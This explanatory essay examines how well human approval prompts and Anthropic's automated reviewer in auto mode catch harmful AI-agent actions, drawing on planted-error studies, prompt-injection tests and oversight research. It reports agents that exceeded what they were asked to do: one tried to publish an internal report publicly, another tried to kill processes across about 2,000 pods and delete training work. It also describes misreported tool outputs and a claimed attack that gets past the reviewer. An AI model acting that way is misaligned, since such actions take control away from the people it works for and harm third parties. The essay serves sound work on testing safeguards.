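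In the payment example, adding a person as a second check behind the reviewer costs more than it saves. A reviewer that catches 89% of harmful payments reduces the expected loss per payment from $10 to about $1.10. A person who catches 5.2% of the remainder saves about 6 cents, but the prompt costs $1. Her check would break even only if a harmful payment lost about $175,000 instead of $10,000. Few of the tenant's decisions involve that much money, but deleting a company's customer database might.

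### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic's commercial interest in automated review is relevant here too. The project was artificial, and the testers had nothing to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete her employer's data has a much stronger reason to stop than someone paid to finish an exercise. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

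It is also unclear how many of them could recognise a dangerous command. The announcement's text calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, calls them developers.

The most important missing figure is the reviewer's false-block rate. A reviewer that blocked every command it found complicated could also catch 89% of the dangerous ones, but it would be useless for work. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer was useful. It doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct.

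For clearly dangerous commands, these flaws probably do not reverse the ranking, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide. But they make both figures unreliable as estimates for other users and tasks. Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constant prompts, but he points out that 11% of the commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

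### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use between May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

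This comparison has realistic stakes, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Before August, users had to opt in to the automated reviewer, and those who did may have had different projects or habits from those who didn't. Users in the manual approval mode also may not have seen the harmful command, because many users had allow-rules that skip the prompt. A model graded the sessions, so the result depends on how well its severity ratings match the judgement of the people affected.

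The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 500 of the manual ones and 1,500 of the automated ones. At 6.3%, about 32 of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful, compared with 36 of the flagged automated sessions at 2.4%. The automated mode would then have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Nothing suggests that the real numbers looked like this, but readers would need the rate per 1,000 total sessions to rule it out. A randomized trial that counted serious harm in every session would be a much better test.

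### What independent tests found

Independent tests are smaller and used different kinds of errors, so their catch rates vary widely.

| Test | What people had to catch | Caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One clearly dangerous command per person | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in an agent's code | 39% | Not reported |
| Yan, separate approval of every action | Actions beyond what the user had asked for | 59.6% | 5.9% |

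These figures can't be used to rank the designs. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. The actions were also described in plain language, which made them easier to judge than shell commands. Dissanayake and colleagues counted only defects that people both found and fixed, and even within their experiment that share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A catch rate therefore depends on the people checking and the requests they judge, so a company can't assume that a study's rate will apply to its own assistant.

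Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company should be wary of assuming that people become better reviewers just by using its product a lot.

People can also disagree about whether an action is harmful. One of Yan's unwanted actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action separately, 30 allowed the call, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. Excluding it raises the group's catch rate from about 60% to 68%. Testers should therefore report results for each planted request as well as the average.

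Participants in Yan's study reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, including the one that protected them least, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in protection.

### When a person makes the result worse

In Anthropic's table, adding a person can only raise the number of dangerous commands stopped, because either the person or the software can block a command. Many products instead let the person overrule the software, and in Yan's study this let unwanted actions through. In one group, a model reviewed 18 actions and passed 10 to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants approved 46% of the unwanted actions.

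If the software had blocked every action the model flagged as uncertain, it would have stopped all seven unwanted actions, but also three of the eleven that the task required. With participants deciding, 97% of the required actions went ahead. Participants approved most of the required actions that the model had flagged, but also almost half of the unwanted ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unwanted actions do. It may be worthwhile if the risk is an unrequested airport call, but probably isn't if the risk is a permanent deletion.

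Studies of people working with AI have found a similar problem for years. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better.

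These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss was no longer detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023. It also notes that the loss appeared in decision tasks, while human-AI combinations did better at creating content.

A newer analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.35). If performance follows a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 36th percentile of the better one's solo results.

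That comparison is based on only 171 results from studies that also tested the AI alone, and those results varied greatly. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain. Most importantly for approval prompts, these analyses cover performance on tasks in general, not whether people stop a rare harmful action. They are a good reason to test the AI alone, the person alone and the two together, but they can't predict the results.

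In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation, but it suggests a way to divide the work in the tenant's case. The software could check whether the web address is malicious, which she can't judge well, and leave the date to her, since she knows best whether she wants to move out in May.

### Evidence before reliance

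Green examines what happens when institutions skip this kind of test. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found little evidence to support any of the three approaches. A token human signature can satisfy the first, people often use discretion badly, and the usual features of meaningful oversight, such as explanations, have not reliably helped people detect errors.

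Green's second objection is that a nominal human check can do harm by reassuring the public about a flawed system and shifting the blame to the person nearest to it. He describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was disciplined, but the people who chose the software had made the more important decision.

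Green proposes that an agency publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public approval. Much of his evidence comes from risk scores and similar predictions, which differ from the requests an AI agent makes. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, and cites a case in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors. But his demand for evidence applies well to assistants. A company that tells users "you stay in control" should be able to show, by planting errors, how often users stop them.

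### Testing people without spying on them

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, which may not reflect how people behave at work. Employers can partly address this by planting errors in real work. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

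They also warn that this is workplace surveillance. An employer can easily reuse records collected to improve a prompt when deciding whom to promote or dismiss. The catch rate can also stop being a reliable measure once people have a reason to game it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each missed canary may refuse anything unfamiliar, which raises the catch rate but slows everyone's work. She may also learn what canaries look like and miss real attacks that look different. Gaube and colleagues describe the opposite pressure, from productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. An employer who sets such targets and also punishes missed canaries is holding reviewers responsible for a conflict the employer created.

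More intrusive tracking adds little. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart and breathing signals with a watch, but neither reliably predicted whether someone would find a defect. Keyboard records were more informative. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that counts time without typing as idleness could therefore mislead an employer into penalising people who are thinking.

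Canaries can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. One said he had begun to suspect traps. Practice may explain part of the gain. The alertness may also fade quickly. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to doubt that an occasional canary will keep reviewers alert all week.

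An employer can limit the intrusion by telling staff that some requests are planted, reporting results by team or by type of prompt, and deleting individual records after a short time. If most people miss the same planted request, the prompt needs rewriting. Each reviewer should see her own results, which she can use to decide when to take a break. If the work is so dangerous that a manager must see them too, the employer should tell reviewers beforehand and give them a way to challenge the results.

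Secret canaries are harder to justify with private users. A false request to send $900 to a stranger could frighten the tenant, and once she learns that some warnings are fake, she may take a real one less seriously. The company can instead pay volunteers who have agreed to receive secret canaries on test accounts. It can also offer the tenant a short, clearly labelled practice session in which she looks for the one bad request among ten.

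## Keeping safeguards effective as models improve

A test with planted errors measures how well a safeguard works for one model and one group of users, and both will change. In the earlier payment example, the expected loss was $10 per payment, so a $1 prompt that catches half of the harmful payments saves $5 per payment. If a better model makes only a tenth as many harmful payments, the prompt saves 50 cents, which is less than it costs.

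But users may give a better model bigger jobs. If a harmful payment now costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, the expected loss is $10 again. If users also catch only 5% of the harmful requests, because they have stopped reading requests that are almost always fine, the prompt still saves just 50 cents of that $10.

Researchers and companies disagree about what to do in that situation. Some want to rebuild users' attention, some want software to do most of the checking, and some want users to watch and interrupt rather than approve each step. Others think people should keep making certain decisions even if software makes fewer mistakes.

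### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents normally makes users inattentive. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over a task, users have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and these skills fade. Users also lose track of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Because the agent produces more steps than they can follow, they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it reads well or cites sources. Beginners may be worse off, because someone who learns a task with an agent may never acquire the skills to check the agent's work.

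More capable models aren't necessarily easier for a human reviewer to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that improving models' reasoning also increased tool hallucination, where a model invents a tool, uses one wrongly or misreports its output. Such errors look plausible and are hard to check. The written reasoning that might reveal them has also become harder to monitor in at least one leading model.

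Careless approvals could also make later models worse, even if no developer intends it, because training on them rewards a model for making requests that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues would train on approvals only if the developer also checks them against an independent measure of how well people oversee the model. One such measure could be how often people catch deliberately planted errors.

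The evidence for this position is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. Much of the research on fading skills concerns AI use in general, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people caught fewer of the commands as sessions went on. This fits the argument, but tiredness within one session isn't the same as losing a skill over a year. A stronger test would follow people who supervise agents over many months and measure their catch rate at the beginning and end.

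Some proposed remedies require an alert overseer. Before an important approval, for example, the software could display the question "what evidence would change your mind?" Training can teach people to notice when their attention is slipping, and regular work without AI can maintain their skills. Other remedies still help when the overseer's judgement is poor. An employer can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long shifts, audit past decisions and drop targets that reward volume. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies because they don't expect any single one to be enough.

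An employer would have to impose most of these measures, so they do little for the tenant. She could still answer an occasional letter from her landlord herself, and her assistant could ask for her view before drafting a reply to anything with legal consequences. Neither step would help much if she uses the assistant because she has no time for letters.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

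- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Agents may also change faster than people can adapt to them.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely study them closely, and that no display cures the fatigue of a long session. The experiment in which a clearer trace made people more confident without helping them catch more errors supports this reply.
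- **Well-aligned models will not need oversight.** They answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Training on users' preferences would not fill the gap, because users prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

The replies are strongest against the claim that oversight needs no deliberate effort. They are weaker against a proposal that accepts that users are poor reviewers and gives most of the reviewing to another model. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks, but as a supplement to human review.

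### Letting software review most actions

Auto mode, the setting in which Claude Code's automated reviewer replaces most prompts, puts this proposal into practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through a fixed order:

1. Claude Code applies rules that the user or her employer has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
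2. With a few exceptions, it lets through actions that only read information and edits inside the project folder.
3. The automated reviewer judges almost everything else, comparing the action with what the user asked for and with a list of dangerous kinds of action.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason. It can then look for a safer way or ask the user.

A separate filter scans web pages, files and other incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

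The original reviewer made a fast pass that blocked any doubtful action, then a slower pass that reconsidered only the blocked actions. Anthropic published the error rates for each pass.

| Test set | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

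The second pass can release an action but can't catch one that the first pass let through, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts false blocks from 850 to 40. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These results also come from an older reviewer, and Anthropic has since changed the model and the rules.

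In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A stronger model may make fewer such errors, but it can't establish consent from a conversation in which the user never made her wishes clear. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally check important changes to live systems.

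### What auto mode refuses and when it asks

Auto mode has hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block applies regardless of what the user wants. The built-in hard block covers sending private data, such as code or passwords, to an outside destination, and the user can get around it only by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. Soft blocks cover destructive actions that the user may have good reason to want, such as overwriting a project's shared history.

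A user can lift a soft block by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the shared history, but an explicit request to overwrite the history of one branch authorises that. An approval normally covers only the action the user named, as it would with a good consent prompt.

The reviewer also treats limits the user states in conversation as reasons to block an action. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should stop the agent from deploying the new version before then. But when a conversation grows long, the software condenses it and may drop that message, so a limit that must hold belongs in a fixed rule outside the conversation.

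Some requests go directly to the user instead of the reviewing model. This happens when an organisation has required approval for a connected service, or when a tool's maker has marked a step as needing the user's consent. This exception is important because judging an action safe is different from obtaining consent to it.

Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Automatic review resumes once the user approves the action. If the reviewer doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. If no one is available to answer a prompt, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues with the rest of the task.

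These fallbacks catch an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but they miss a single serious action that the reviewer wrongly allows, because no block occurs. Also, like Bainbridge's plant operators, the user has to step in when the situation is already unusual, perhaps after hours with nothing to decide. A useful fallback prompt would therefore show the next command along with a short history of the blocks and the state of the work.

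Anthropic has extended this design quickly since introducing it in March 2026 as a research preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, auto mode became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. In Anthropic's browser extension, the corresponding "Automatically approve" mode is already the default in one of the side panels, although some actions remain blocked in every mode.

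The published safety figures cover only Claude Code. Software developers can usually recover an earlier file from version history, and they can test their work before releasing it. A tenant can't take back a message once her landlord has read it, and no automatic test will show that its tone was wrong. Anthropic says it used its findings to improve the feature across its products, but a company that makes automatic review the default for letters and bookings needs safety figures for those tasks too.

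### Outside tests and Willison's doubts

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested auto mode in Claude Code. It inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to improve auto mode's reviewer. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that changes a reviewer therefore has to retest it on the attacks it used to catch as well as those it missed.

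Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with the automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, which could change the result. Anthropic describes the work with Apollo as a pilot and doesn't say who paid for it.

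The absence of successful attacks shows little about what the automated reviewer adds, because most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. With no reviewer and no approval prompts, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average. The test also contained only 72 different scenarios, so attacks could plausibly succeed in up to about 4% of new scenarios of the same kind.

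Willison worries more about such attacks than about an agent's accidents. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode even blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program. Willison later added a correction saying that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent was not following hidden instructions. The claim therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows how much a test can leave out.

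Both men conclude that users should limit what an agent can reach. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping passwords away from them. This protection doesn't depend on a person or a model recognising the attack. However, an agent without network access or passwords can do less, and users may loosen the sandbox's restrictions as soon as they become inconvenient. An automated reviewer is still useful inside a sandbox, especially for checking actions that the sandbox has to permit.

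### From approving steps to interrupting work

A third group is less alarmed by the decline in approvals, because experienced users may supervise in another way. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

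Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Other figures in the study are consistent with this, as the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

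On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

Anthropic's wider sample covered almost a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On that evidence, most of what agents do is low-risk, and approving every step would take a lot of attention and add little protection. Anthropic therefore advises lawmakers not to require such approval and to ask instead whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

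The same figures could also mean that oversight has become weaker. Even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns, and The Decoder summed up the result as more freedom without much more intervention. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. Users stopped the agent to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If these shares hold for experienced users, they stop the agent to inform or correct it in about three turns in 100.

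The averages can't show whether the people who turned approvals off are the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may watch closely while others leave the room. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more input however carefully they supervise. Because the study compares people at different levels of experience, some of the difference between the groups may come from who keeps using the product.

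The figure of 73% is an upper bound because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes counted human involvement where Anthropic's check found none. Human involvement was also lower for more complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The 0.8% of actions that could not be undone amount to about 8,000 out of almost a million.

Interrupting works only if someone is watching and notices the problem before the harm is done. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than the half hour Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open at once. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. He may review the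 finished work thoroughly in the morning, but he can't interrupt the agent while he sleeps.

Auto mode has also changed the conditions that the February study described. At that time, users gained experience before they gave up approvals, but new users now start without them. New users do have an automated reviewer, which users who switched approvals off in the past often lacked. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's instructions call for it. Anthropic described such questions in February as an important kind of oversight, so longer uninterrupted work does not by itself show that users have moved to a better form of supervision.

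Designers can test whether users would stop an agent in time by giving volunteers one that makes a mistake partway through a simulated task, then measuring how many people stop it and how long they take. If most notice after four minutes and the damage occurs after one, the stop button offers little protection. The designers can slow the agent at that point or have it wait for approval.

### Decisions that should stay with people

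The three positions so far mostly compare how well people and software prevent harm. Another argument for human approval is that certain decisions belong to a person, even if she makes more mistakes than the software. This argument rests on self-determination and accountability, which don't always justify giving the decision to the same person.

Self-determination depends on whose life a decision shapes, so a tenant should decide about her own lease even if software can predict her answer. The software can point out that the rent has risen or the notice period ends on Friday, and it may be much better than she is at catching mistakes about such facts. But until she has chosen, or at least formed a preference, there is no right answer for it to predict.

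Accountability means someone must be able to explain a decision, answer to the people it harmed and put things right. Software can't do this, but the responsible person need not be the user. If the assistant leaks a neighbour's phone number because of a design fault, the company should answer for it, even if the tenant approved every step. Green's case of the Detroit detective shows how a human check can shift blame to the person nearest the system. Keeping someone in the loop for accountability is therefore fair only if she has the information, time and authority to refuse.

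The evidence for this position is mostly moral argument, though some heavy users of agents seem to act on it. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. The Nuro engineer switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, and he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set up auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks every step that touches live systems and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A vendor selected these customers, and their habits don't show that anyone was safer. But two of the three still approve communication with colleagues themselves, even though the risk of technical damage there is usually small and the article promotes automatic review.

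This principle leads to avoidable errors when one check has to do everything. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the software caught far more than the people did. But a product can give software and people different powers. The software can veto a payment to a fraudulent account, and the tenant can decide whether to make a legitimate one. Neither can make the other's decision. This still takes her attention, so it suits a short list of decisions, such as signing a contract or sending a message about something personal, rather than every calendar entry.

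### What a user's approval cannot govern

Some actions are outside the user's authority to approve. In a 2026 incident that Anthropic describes from its own staff's use of agents, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The employee had asked only for an internal upload, and an employee usually can't consent to publication on the company's behalf.

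In another case, during a long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a shared computer cluster). It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of specialised chips. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped both agents before any damage occurred. The company chose to publish these incidents as successes, so they can't show how often the reviewer fails.

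In a smaller case, a user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that this job could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had asked "Cancel this job?", the user might well have said yes, but she could not have given permission on behalf of a colleague who owned it.

During a company's own tests and training runs, there may be no user to ask for approval. If an agent reaches beyond the test, the people affected haven't agreed to anything, and a better-written approval prompt can't protect them. They depend on the precautions the company takes beforehand. The company can isolate the agent, give it credentials that work only for the task, and forbid it to act on resources it didn't create. The company also needs someone with the authority to stop the run, and an alarm that reaches that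 person in time.

### When to loosen, tighten or move a check

The four positions lead to different actions depending on what a company finds when it tests its safeguards. The table lists common findings and the change each one supports.

| Finding | Change to the check |
|---|---|
| On the same planted requests, software catches more than people do, and mistakes are small and reversible | Loosen: let software decide and have people sample the results |
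| The software keeps blocking one harmless routine | Loosen: allow that exact routine, not the whole category |
| The agent gets a new model, a new tool or more authority | Tighten: restore the check until the tests have been repeated |
| People miss more planted errors as the number of prompts grows | Move: replace small approvals with a review of the plan or the finished work |
| People approve harmful requests because they can't see the effect | Move: ask at the point where the effect is visible |
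| The harm would fall on someone who isn't using the product | Move: use a fixed limit or an independent reviewer |
| The decision shapes the user's own life or speaks in her name | Keep it with the user, and let software check the facts |

A company needs more evidence than a run of good weeks before it loosens a check. If experts examine n actions and find no harmful ones, the true rate is probably below 3/n. In the original payment example, with a loss of $10,000 and a catch rate of 50%, a $1 prompt stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.02% of payments are harmful. Experts would have to examine about 15,000 payments without finding a harmful one to show that. The company can often remove a prompt sooner by lowering the possible loss. If it caps payments at $1,000, experts need to examine only about 1,500.

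Users' approvals can't stand in for those expert checks. In one test of *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, the system skipped its check on plans it considered low-risk because a simulated user's approval rate was 95%. This rule is doubtful, because a user who approves everything without reading would lose her checks soonest. The share of planted errors that a user catches would be a better basis for skipping checks. *Hedwig* also has a sound rule, which keeps the check in place when there are signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user seems to prefer.

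Safety evidence from an old model only partly applies to a new one. The new model may make fewer errors but different ones, and DelusionEval found that newer models did not always behave more safely in long conversations. A company should therefore repeat the earlier tests, including long sessions, on each new model before giving it the old model's permissions. The company can release the change to a small group first, keep the previous settings for everyone else and compare serious harm per 1,000 sessions in the two groups.

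Companies should need less evidence to tighten safeguards than to relax them. One serious near miss is enough reason to restore the approval prompt for that kind of action while someone investigates. Investigators should also check whether a prompt would have helped. If the user could not have recognised the danger, the company should narrow the agent's access instead of adding a prompt that she will answer wrongly.

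A check's effectiveness also depends on who can loosen it. Claude Code ignores changes to the reviewer's rules if they come from settings stored in a project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. In an organisation, however, a developer's personal exceptions can override the employer's soft blocks, so an employer who wants a firm limit has to write a rule that forbids the action outright. Similarly, the tenant's assistant may suggest that she stop approving calendar entries one by one, but she should make that change herself on a settings page that shows which actions will no longer need her approval.
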